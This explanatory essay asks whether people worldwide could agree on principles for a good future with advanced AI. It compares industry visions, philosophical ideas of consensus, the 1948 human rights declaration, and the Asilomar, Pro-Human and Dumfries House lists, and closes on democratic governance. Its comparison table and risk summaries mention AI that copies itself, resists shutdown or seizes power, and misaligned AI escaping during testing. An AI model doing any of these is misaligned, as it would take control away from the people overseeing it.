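# Can the world agree on principles for a good future with advanced AI?

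## What it would mean to agree on principles for a good future with AI

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Some of them also want to build superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who take these plans seriously expect such systems to change medicine, work and government, and they have written at length about what could go wrong. They have written much less about what a good result would be, and they disagree about it.

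Writing about a good future with AI comes in two forms, visions and principles. A vision describes a future that its author thinks is good, and sometimes how to reach it. A principle is a general statement for guiding many decisions, such as "the benefits of AI should be shared fairly". Two people with quite different visions can still accept some of the same principles, which is one reason companies, governments and researchers keep drafting lists of them. It remains an open question whether people of every culture and outlook could accept one list, and whether anybody should want them to.

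### What the leading visions promise

The best-known vision from inside the industry is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, he imagines the world five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

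His boldest guess is that AI could speed up progress in biology tenfold. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most of this progress, and that roughly one arrives each year. The same few researchers tend to make them, often years after they first became possible, so a much larger supply of talent should produce many more. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments have to be done in sequence and cells take time to grow. A tenfold speed-up would fit fifty to a hundred years of medical progress into five to ten, a "compressed 21st century" in which most cancer disappears and people live to about 150.

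He is less sure about areas outside medicine. He hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same five to ten years. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, deny chips to its rivals, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support its strategy. He admits that he has few clear answers about work. He thinks AI will eventually do nearly everything so cheaply that the current economic system will stop making sense. A large basic income might be part of what replaces it, or AI systems might run the economy and distribute resources by some standard derived from human values.

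Amodei's later essays focus more on whether institutions can cope with AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote the January 2026 sequel, "The Adolescence of Technology", to jar people and detail the risks, though he remains optimistic. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists risks including AI systems that seize power, autocracies that use AI for repression, and individuals who build bioweapons. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI would bring. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared those systems to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

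Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, writes mainly about abundance. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these two "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. He proposes first solving alignment, which he describes as getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and preventing any one person, company or country from dominating it. Users would have wide freedom within broad bounds, which he says society has to choose and should start discussing soon.

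In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Amodei and Altman by asking what people would live for if every practical problem were solved. Amodei touches on this too, but is relaxed about it. He says that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind, and he thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships. That may satisfy someone who already lives for family and friends, but a surgeon who lives for being needed has more to lose. Even abundant cures and cheap energy would not settle their disagreement.

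### What the visions leave out

A 2026 survey posted on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, compares the companies' visions with those of philosophers and AI safety researchers. The survey, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, criticizes company leaders for mostly pointing to cured diseases, solved energy problems, better education and greater wealth when they describe AI going well. Nearly every other vision takes those gains for granted. The gains leave open who holds power afterwards, and goods such as status stay scarce however rich everyone becomes.

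The criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei gives one of his five main sections to peace and governance, and Altman's more recent writing puts the spread of power first. But it does hold on the details. Amodei says a good deal about which states should lead, but leaves how people will get an income to a later "societal conversation". Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, but does not specify which processes.

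The survey's author sorts the remaining visions into five main groups, which overlap and which people can combine.

| Group | What its supporters hope for | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Wealth grows so much that cooperation pays better than conflict | People care more about what they have than about outranking others, and defence is cheaper than attack |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities pursue their own ideas of a good life, and nobody imposes one on the rest | Some institution can protect weak communities from far stronger actors |
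| Waypoint futures | Humanity puts off irreversible choices and keeps reflecting | Learning more is worth the delay, and the institutions that keep options open do not themselves become permanent |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a bounded part of the universe in return for survival | Superintelligent AI has some reason to make the deal and to honour it |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and helps to bring it about | The AI can do this without distorting the preferences it studies |

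Some of these groups describe an outcome, and others describe a process. A cosmic bargain succeeds only if the parties reach the settlement it describes. A liberal pluralist can call even a very strange future a success, as long as people got there freely. Processes seem easier to agree on, because nobody has to know in advance which outcome to aim for.

Most of the visions also lack an account of the transition, which the author considers the part people could most readily act on. They describe a stable state and skip the years before it, when AI is already powerful, the institutions for managing it are unfinished, and power is still contested. Even if everyone believed that abundance was ten years off and would make conflict pointless, each government and company would still have ten years in which a head start might become permanent, and so a reason to race for one.

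Others have noticed the same emptiness. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, an organiser's report on LessWrong, another discussion site, describes the best available plan as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the companies' vision of a society shared with trillions of AI beings is "a void", and that he has no idea himself what a good one would look like. These people move in overlapping circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey's sources are also narrow, as its author concedes. They come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and hardly at all from religious or non-Western thought, so the survey is a poor guide to what the whole world might accept.

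It is more useful for explaining why people disagree. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI will tolerate concentrated power. Someone who mainly fears lock-in, an arrangement of values or power that later generations can't change, will want power spread out even if that causes some disorder. And someone who thinks a capable enough reasoner could discover moral truth has more reason to trust a single process of reflection. Part of the disagreement over good futures is therefore about facts, and evidence might shift it. The author also finds that people agree more easily on what would be a disaster than on what would be a good life.

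### Aims, limits and procedures

Three people could all endorse the principle that the benefits of AI should be shared fairly and still disagree about how much money to redistribute. In a country of 100 million adults where AI adds $1 trillion a year to total income, an egalitarian who wants equal shares would pool the whole amount and give each adult $10,000. The second person wants a guaranteed minimum income. If 20 million adults fall short of that minimum by an average of $5,000, the guarantee costs $100 billion, and the remaining $900 billion stays with whoever earned it. The third believes in open markets. For her, fairness means that nobody faces a barrier to buying, building or investing in AI, and the state transfers nothing.

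The sentence states an aim. One could turn it into a limit by saying that nobody may end up poorer because of AI. The second reader would probably welcome this and the egalitarian might accept it as a start, but the believer in markets would see it as a ban on competition, since a firm that uses AI well takes customers from one that does not. One could also turn it into a procedure, under which an elected legislature divides the gains. The believer in markets would then worry that a majority will vote itself other people's earnings, and the egalitarian would worry that the owners of AI will buy the election. Rewriting a principle in this way does not end the argument, but it can help, because people who will never agree on an outcome sometimes agree to hold a vote.

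In *What do we want from AI?*, Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed a range of documents from governments and international bodies and concluded that they largely set limits on where AI should go. He thinks the Montréal Declaration of 2018 is somewhat more positive, and his summary of it shows how one list can mix all the kinds of principle. AI must let the well-being of all sentient beings grow (an aim), must not restrict people's choice of lifestyle (a limit), and must be open to scrutiny, debate and control (a procedure).

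Company lists also mix aims, limits and procedures. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Universal prosperity, a future in which everyone can have an excellent life, is an aim. Democratization combines a limit on the concentration of power with a procedure for making decisions. Adaptability is a procedure for changing the other four, and Altman says he can imagine trading some empowerment for more resilience. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that this reserves OpenAI the right to change course. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but this gives outsiders no power to stop a change.

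### Accepted by everyone, or applied to everyone

Calling a principle "universal" can mean that it is acceptable to people of every culture and outlook, or that it applies to everyone whether or not they accept it, as a tax law applies to citizens who detest it. Only the first meaning involves agreement, though writers on AI easily confuse the two. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but one company wrote it. Fisher's "we" includes the broad spectrum of humans who have to live with AI, and he says in the same paragraph that he writes from a liberal, non-libertarian viewpoint. A pro-market reader is part of that "we" but may not share his list.

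Amodei's case is harder because he grants that his vision embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with, yet he also believes that many attempts to imagine a good world lead "roughly here". His argument starts from the claim that children should not die of a disease we can prevent, which hardly anyone denies. From there it is a short step to saying that everyone's children have an equal right to the cure, and another to saying that people should join forces to provide it. Similar steps lead from the wish to punish violence to consistent laws, and from the wish to run one's own life to democracy.

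The starting points are probably close to universal, but the later steps are more doubtful. A person can want to run their own life and still prefer a monarchy or the rule of religious elders. The coalition of democracies is even harder to reconcile with universal acceptance, because Amodei intends to isolate its adversaries until accepting its terms is their best option. A government that signs for that reason accepts the terms only in a weak sense.

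### Agreeing on words, reasons and cases

Even sincere acceptance can be shallow, because people who accept the same text may disagree about what it requires. Suppose an AI system designs a one-dose malaria vaccine and a company holds the patent. Of the three readers, the egalitarian would cancel the patent. The second would keep it and have governments buy doses for people who cannot pay. The believer in markets would also keep it, arguing that the prospect of profit got the research funded, and would wait for competition to lower the price.

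People can also agree on a case without agreeing on a principle. In a severe outbreak, all three readers of "shared fairly" might support giving out free doses immediately, though the believer in markets would do so because an epidemic ruins trade. People can also agree on a principle for different reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic may support a guaranteed minimum as a duty to the poor, and a shopkeeper may support it because destitute people buy little. They will mostly decide cases alike because they support the same thing. The three readers of "shared fairly" have no such consensus, because each takes the phrase to mean a different principle.

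Anyone who drafts a list therefore faces a trade-off. More people will sign a list with general wording, but such a list helps decide fewer cases. Altman's remark that governments "may need to consider new economic models" is general enough that all three readers could sign it.

### Four views and what divides them

Some people think a short common list can win wide agreement and still be worth having; the Dumfries House Principles are one attempt. Others would seek agreement on conditions instead of a shared goal. One such condition is exit rights, meaning a person's effective ability to leave a community and join or found another. Another is what MacAskill calls viatopia, a stage from which society would be likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A third group would use a method to handle the disagreement, either having AI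 extrapolate what people would want on reflection or letting the parties bargain. A fourth group thinks nobody should seek a universal list at all.

Four questions divide these camps, and there is evidence on each. How much do people already agree? If they agree only about disasters, a list of limits is more realistic than a list of aims. Does a fair procedure for discussion bring them closer, or does it mainly make their differences clearer? Can a fixed rule combine the views that still differ into one list that people would recognise as theirs? And do governments and companies keep the principles they adopt? If they mostly do not, the sentence the three readers disagree about will not affect where money goes.

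## The view that a short common list can be agreed

People who favour a short common list accept that humanity will not agree on what makes a good life. They think people can still agree on a list, because it can record what they want done or prevented and leave out why.

Supporters also think it would be a mistake to wait for deeper agreement. Philosophers have argued about the good life for more than two thousand years, and several companies hope to build superintelligence soon. A modest list ready in time for the first hard decisions would be more useful than a complete one that comes later. If people from rival camps supported the list, it would also be hard to dismiss as one side's programme.

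### Agreement without shared reasons

Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He wanted to explain how a democracy can stay stable for generations when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. He proposed that they first work out principles for their main political institutions only, using ideas already familiar in democratic life and taking nothing from any one religion or moral theory. Each citizen then asks whether their own outlook supports those principles. A religious believer and a follower of Immanuel Kant, for example, can both support religious freedom without accepting each other's argument for it. The believer might think God wants faith to be free, while the Kantian might think people must govern themselves by their own reason.

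Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as neither side can win. His example of a modus vivendi was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the principles even when they become strong enough to ignore them. The difference matters for AI because one company or country might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest.

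John Rawls did not expect everyone to join his overlapping consensus, which covers only people willing to cooperate with others on fair terms. He also shortened the list of rights in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which deals with relations between societies. The human rights he named there include life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not democracy, because he wanted decent societies without democratic government to be able to accept them.

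In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that judges on the same court often agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of law. Ordinary people may likewise agree to protect an endangered species although one thinks nature has value in itself, another worries about the ecosystem, and a third hopes the species will yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements save time, and that they show respect because the losers lose one decision without being told that their deepest beliefs are false.

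Rawls and Sunstein give almost opposite advice to someone drafting a list. Rawls thought that the deeper a conflict goes, the more abstract people have to become to find common ground. Sunstein recommended seeking agreement on particular cases. He knew that people also agree on abstractions while disagreeing about cases, as when the people writing a constitution all endorse free speech without settling what it covers. Most lists of AI principles consist of abstractions of this kind.

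### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is the best-known attempt to write one list for the whole world. A United Nations commission under Eleanor Roosevelt began drafting it in 1947. John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who ran the UN's human rights division, and his staff compiled the first draft from national constitutions and outside proposals. The French jurist René Cassin reorganised it, and delegates then argued over the wording for more than a year.

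The delegates removed some of the reasons that would have divided them. An early version of the first article described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to mention God. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, replied that his country's large population had its own traditions, and that he was not asking to include them in the text. The delegates deleted "by nature" and Brazil withdrew its proposal. Hansa Mehta of India objected to "all men", so the article now begins with "all human beings".

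On 10 December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none. Eight states abstained: the Soviet Union, five other communist states, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, gave the best-known explanation of how this was possible. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had compiled a volume of thinkers' views on human rights, and Maritain wrote the introduction. In it he recalled someone's surprise that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The story is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the people UNESCO heard from were Western, as the historian Mark Goodale found in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018).

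The abstentions also don't fit this view very well, because they were largely about the rights themselves. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion and to equal rights in marriage. South Africa, which had just begun to build apartheid, thought the list went much too far. But reasons sometimes mattered less than one might expect. Pakistan's foreign minister, Zafrulla Khan, defended the right to change religion on Islamic grounds, so two Muslim governments drew opposite conclusions about the same clause.

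The American Anthropological Association had raised a more basic objection in 1947. In a statement drafted mainly by Melville Herskovits, its board argued that people develop their values within a culture, and that science has no method for ranking one culture above another. It asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not just state the values of Western Europe and America. The association had a point about who was represented, since the UN then had only 58 members and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. But as the anthropologist Julian Steward replied the following year, tolerating every culture would mean tolerating the intolerant ones.

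Later events favoured the Declaration's supporters. Many newly independent countries used its language in their constitutions, 171 states reaffirmed it in Vienna in 1993, and the association itself adopted a statement in support of human rights in 1999. But governments can sign for many reasons, so their signatures don't show what their citizens believe.

Maritain had also warned, correctly, that people who accept the same rights would rank them differently. The UN took until 1966 to turn the Declaration into binding treaties, and it split the rights between two of them. The United States has never ratified the one on economic and social rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. The agreement on the list was real, but it did not settle which rights should give way when they conflict.

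### Who writes the lists for AI

People who draft AI principles use much the same method as Humphrey. They collect earlier proposals, merge the ones that overlap, and ask a group of people to revise them. The results depend heavily on who they invite.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the attendees as AI researchers, ethicists and industry leaders. By the institute's account, its staff drew up a draft from earlier reports and asked invitees for comments. Small groups at the conference then reworked the items, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90 per cent of attendees approved. Of the 23 principles that remained, five concern research, 13 ethics and values, and five the longer term. Thousands of people later signed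 them.

The 90 per cent threshold is high, but it measures agreement only among people who had accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI. Anyone who was not there, whether a trade unionist or an imam, had no vote.

Nine years later, the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a very different group wrote in several workshops and ratified in New Orleans. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both endorsed it. The institute published a favourable poll of Americans with the announcement.

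Hardin names no AI company among the movement's supporters. The announcement mentions no rule excluding companies, but few would have felt welcome, since it describes the movement as a response to Silicon Valley's "reckless race-to-replace humans".

Hardin says the declaration has 33 principles, while the newspaper Dawn reported 34. The text lists seven, six, seven, six and seven items under its five headings, which makes 33.

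The signatories accept only "the spirit" of these items, a much weaker commitment than the item-by-item approval the organisers asked for at Asilomar, so Bannon and Rice may each reject several of them. The alliance crosses American party lines, but nearly all the supporters in the announcement are American, and one of them praises the principles for serving "the good of the American worker".

The institute's two lists suggest that what a group agrees on depends partly on who attends. Several sentences are almost the same in both, including the statement that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Both groups also wanted people to be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. But the items about the most powerful systems became much stricter. The 2017 group wanted "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself, while the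 2026 group wants nobody to build such systems. The 2017 group would have allowed superintelligence in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, but the 2026 group would prohibit it for now. The absence of company researchers from the 2026 group probably explains part of this change. Nine years of rapid progress in AI may explain the rest, since it could have changed the minds of people who attended both times.

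### Did the companies endorse the Dumfries House Principles?

AI companies had a central place in the meeting that led to the ten Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III invited around 60 figures from the technology industry to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. The foundation published the principles on 4 December. The King mentioned "robust" debate and some disagreement, but because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which proposals failed or who opposed them.

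News reports conflict about whether the companies formally adopted the principles. *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats*, from the British broadcaster LBC, reported that leading firms had "agreed" them. *Re Carlo riunisce le big tech*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, said that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "sottoscrivono" the document, a verb that can mean either "sign" or "subscribe to". But Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reported that none of the companies formally signed, citing royal sources who told the Press Association that the companies' help with drafting and presence at the launch showed voluntary support. *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος*, from the Greek site Newsit, also reported that they signed no official document.

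The publisher's own announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), fits the second account better. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose people contributed, and it lists no signatories. Its closest thing to a corporate endorsement is from George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments and said "we welcome" the principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised them at the launch. But there is no good evidence that any company formally bound itself to the text.

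Even a signature would not have shown an overlapping consensus. The principles are voluntary, and a company can praise them without giving anything up while it has no lead over its rivals and governments are considering regulation. Rawls's test is whether the company would still support them after gaining a decisive lead.

### The two lists of 2026 side by side

The ten Dumfries headings are short and general. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces them and notes that each comes with "practical implications", some of which appear in news reports. With these implications included, the text is closer to the Pro-Human AI Declaration than the headings alone would suggest.

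| Subject | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must remain in control of AI and be able to override it | Humans must stay accountable "where stakes are ultimate", as in decisions to kill or convict |
| Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" |
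| Catastrophic dangers | No AI that can copy itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | International red lines on bioweapons, self-copying AI and attacks on critical systems |
| Power | No AI monopolies, and democratic support for major changes to work and society | No unaccountable power, and no right to govern that comes from technical power |
| Honesty | Accurate claims about what systems can do, and labels on AI-generated content | AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design" |
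| Benefits | Broad sharing of benefits and prosperity | Fair sharing of benefits and burdens |
| Children | No exploitation through emotional attachment | Protection from manipulation, and better access to education |
| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives | Accountability for people who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards |
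| Legal status of AI | No legal personhood | No position on AI's "ultimate form" |
| Progress | AI tools that amplify human abilities, provided people can control them | AI as "an essential engine of human progress" |
| Environment | No principle | AI must serve the environment as well as people |

The lists are most alike on catastrophic dangers and the manipulation of children. Disasters are again easier to agree on than aims, but the proposed remedies differ. The Pro-Human group would forbid AI that can copy itself, while the Dumfries text calls for an international agreement on it.

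The Dumfries text and the Pro-Human coalition are furthest apart on superintelligence. OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, so it was unlikely to help write a ban on it. Other participants also had objections. According to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected a coordinated pause at the September meeting and argued that each company is responsible for deploying its own systems safely. The Dumfries text includes a request that developers address "potential existential risks", according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. It therefore acknowledges the danger that worries the coalition but does not include the ban the coalition wants.

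The unions and churches had no reason to open with praise for AI, and their preamble begins with companies racing to replace people as workers, companions and caregivers. They hope for "unprecedented health and prosperity", but only from tools that people can control. The Dumfries drafters put AI's contribution to progress first, and two more of their ten principles are about opportunities in work and education.

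The principle on work, that AI "can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity", is hard to reconcile with what some participants expect. Amodei, whose company took part in the talks, thinks AI will eventually do nearly everything. Perhaps he would count unpaid work, such as raising children or writing music, as fulfilling, but a union official would probably take the principle to mean paid jobs.

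The biggest hidden dispute is over the word "control". Osborne said at the launch that people should always be in control, and the Pro-Human signatories call human control "non-negotiable". Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms experts in every field, tests it thoroughly, and requires a person to approve any decision about killing, criminal conviction or medical care. The company could reasonably claim it followed the Dumfries Principles. The Pro-Human signatories would still want to stop the company, because scientists do not yet agree that anyone can control such a system and the public has not consented to it.

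"Transparent" has a similar problem. The Pro-Human group uses the word to cover several separate duties, including making honest claims about what a system can do, labelling its output and providing a way to trace the cause of a failure. A company could label every picture its AI produces and call that transparency by design, while keeping its safety tests secret. The Dumfries heading on benefits also relies on the phrase "shared fairly", which egalitarians and believers in markets interpret differently.

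The legal status of AI is different because the Dumfries drafters deliberately left it open. The Ditchley Foundation stated that the principles could not resolve what AI might become. Hassabis, speaking for himself, said that AI should be a tool and not a fully autonomous or conscious entity, which is close to the Pro-Human position. He could express that view without asking every participant to share it, much as Sunstein would advise.

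Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and welcomed the Dumfries Principles. But according to Thesis9, he told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as if they alone decide what happens. He can treat the Dumfries text as a first step towards regulation, even if a company treats it as a reason why regulation is less urgent.

### What the counts of principles show

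Long before 2026, several researchers tried to measure agreement by counting which principles recur across documents. Clarke (2019), an Australian consultant, condensed 26 sets of proposals into ten abstract principles and 50 more specific ones. He also counted how many of the 50 each of 22 documents reflected at least modestly. His documents ranged from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to the Future of Life Institute's 2017 list.

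The best-known count of AI ethics principles is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They examined 84 documents and grouped the principles in them under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. They also found that documents using the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it.

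In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, sorting the contents of 200 documents into 17 principles. Transparency again came first, appearing in about 83 per cent of the documents, followed by reliability and safety (78 per cent), justice (about 76 per cent), privacy (about 69 per cent) and accountability (67 per cent). The two teams defined their categories differently, so small changes between the counts mean little, but the order is much the same.

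These numbers are evidence of a common vocabulary, but weaker evidence of worldwide agreement, partly because about two thirds of the documents in the 2023 review came from Western Europe and North America. The documents are also not independent of one another. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles shows that Brazil's national AI strategy uses headings such as "human-centred values and fairness" and "robustness, security and safety". These headings come from the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Brazil's government chose to adopt them, which is some evidence of agreement, but it did not arrive at them independently.

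A principle that appears in many lists can also be missing when a different group writes its own. Privacy ranked among the top five in both reviews, and the Pro-Human declaration includes people's rights over their personal data, but none of the ten Dumfries headings is about privacy.

### Is wide agreement just vagueness?

One objection is that people agree on these lists only because the wording is vague. The blogger dw2 (2026) raises this objection to their own list in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*. Almost anyone can accept "Trust the science", for example, but it doesn't help when scientists disagree. Even the firmest item in the Pro-Human declaration has this problem. It would ban superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but the text does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree.

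dw2 tries to solve the problem by being more specific. One commitment concerns dangerous pathogens and misaligned AI, which could escape while researchers are still testing them, and it requires clear evidence of safety at the design stage. That would rule out the usual practice of building a model first and testing it afterwards, so it is certainly not empty. Other commitments show the cost of being specific. One would give everyone access to technologies that reduce ageing, and another would give weight to the interests of all sentient beings. Someone who thinks a natural lifespan is part of a good life may refuse the first, and a livestock farmer may refuse the second. Since one person wrote the list, nobody knows how many others would accept it.

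The history of the Universal Declaration gives supporters of common lists a better reply. Its fifth article prohibits torture without defining it. In 1984 the UN adopted a convention that does define torture, and states could negotiate the definition because they had already accepted the prohibition. On this view, agreeing on a vague principle is a first step towards agreeing on a precise one. Hassabis seemed to value the Dumfries text as this kind of step when he said that it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values (Khaleej Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

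However, the definition took 36 years, and the states had a permanent organisation in which to negotiate it. The Dumfries Principles have no such body. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, which could provide one. If that fails, companies will go on interpreting the principles for themselves.

Some agreed items are already more precise than the objection suggests. According to Freedom Bunker, the Dumfries text requires that decisions to kill, to convict or to deny someone care or liberty remain real human decisions, not ceremonial approvals. A hospital that let software refuse treatment without a doctor would clearly violate this. But suppose the software ranks patients for a kidney transplant and a doctor approves each ranking after a four-second look. If the rule were a law, a patient could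 ask a court whether the doctor had really made the decision, but under a voluntary principle the hospital and its software supplier can settle that question in their own favor.

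## Democratic governance, transparency and aligned incentives as candidate principles

The hospital can get away with its four-second checks because nobody specified how much attention a real decision takes. Drafters could catch weaknesses like this by testing each candidate principle before listing it.

Four tests matter most for principles meant to win wide agreement and to last. People with different values have to be able to accept each principle and mean the same thing by it. Each principle has to rule something out, or no company or government would need to change its plans. It has to be compatible with the other principles, or people have to at least know which one takes priority in a conflict. It should also still make sense if AI far exceeds human ability.

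Passing one test often makes a candidate principle fail another. Few people would reject "AI should be good for people", but it rules out nothing. A ban on training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power would rule out a great deal, but many people would reject it, and better algorithms might make the limit meaningless within a few years.

Democratic governance, transparency and aligned incentives are among the most popular candidates. They seem to support one another, since voters need information about what companies are doing, and companies with the right incentives would need less watching. But each term covers several proposals, some of which do much better on the tests than others.

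### What "democratic" can mean

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people use the term to mean four things: letting more people use AI, helping more people build it, spreading the profits, and sharing decisions about it. AI companies often use the term without meaning that people should vote on AI. Stability AI and Microsoft, for example, mostly meant that more people would be able to use it.

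Widening access to AI can conflict with sharing decisions about it. Only a small number of researchers would benefit much from an AI system that designs drugs, and a malicious user could use it to design toxins. If the public had a say, it might well restrict access. Seger and colleagues conclude that shared decisions should take priority, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. They want people to accept the democratic process as fair even when they dislike the result, and don't expect it to end in agreement.

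Sharing decisions can mean that citizens vote on AI policy, that the public controls AI companies, or that a company asks the public what values its model should follow. A country could have any one of these without the others.

Voting on policy best fits the term "democratic governance", though a national vote leaves out foreigners whom the same model will affect. Public control of companies is more ambiguous, because an elected government can control a company without giving the public much say. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Officials can issue such an order without a vote, and the foreign customers could not have voted on it anyway.

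Public input into a model's values is usually the weakest form of democratic governance, since the company picks the questions and can ignore the answers. Much of what is called public input is also accidental. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, points out that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice reflects whichever raters the company could afford to hire. Some companies have tried more representative panels, but these are still only advisory.

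### Better decisions, or a right to a say

Philosophers defend democracy either by its results or by values inherent in the method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An argument from results might be that voters know things officials don't, such as which clinic never has a doctor, and that a government facing an election has a strong reason to prevent disasters. The economist Amartya Sen made a famous argument of this kind, observing that no functioning democracy had ever had a major famine.

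Someone who values democracy for its method thinks people are owed a say in the rules they live under, because nobody is born with a right to rule others. On this view, a dictator who passed exactly the laws voters would have chosen would still wrong them.

Evidence can count against the claim that democracy produces good results. *Position* mentions the most obvious evidence, that majorities have often backed discriminatory rules. Someone who supports democracy because people have a right to a say can accept this without changing her view, since it doesn't depend on majorities usually being right.

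The reason for valuing democracy matters when a company disagrees with a vote. Suppose a legislature bans a model that the company's engineers are confident is safe. If democracy is valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, an engineer who is sure the ban is a mistake has some reason to get round it. But if people are owed a say in such decisions, being right about the ban does not justify evading it.

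### Votes that nobody can undo

A majority of 55 per cent could vote to automate the army and the police and put them under a popular president's sole command. Jordan Ezra Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) explains why those voters might never get another choice. A president who wants to cancel an election today needs thousands of people to carry out the order, and many of them would refuse, resign or tell the press. Automated forces would remove that check. Fisher advises designing institutions that could survive a would-be tyrant, on the assumption that voters will one day elect one.

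A defender of democracy seems to face a choice here between overruling a majority and letting it abolish majority rule. The right to a say offers a way out, because people who are 17 today are owed a say next year just as much as this year's voters are owed one now, and the 55 per cent would be taking it from them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes deliberative democracy as a process that corrects itself over time, in which citizens get repeated chances to reopen old decisions. Germany's constitution already protects this to some extent by forbidding any majority, however large, to abolish its basic democratic principles.

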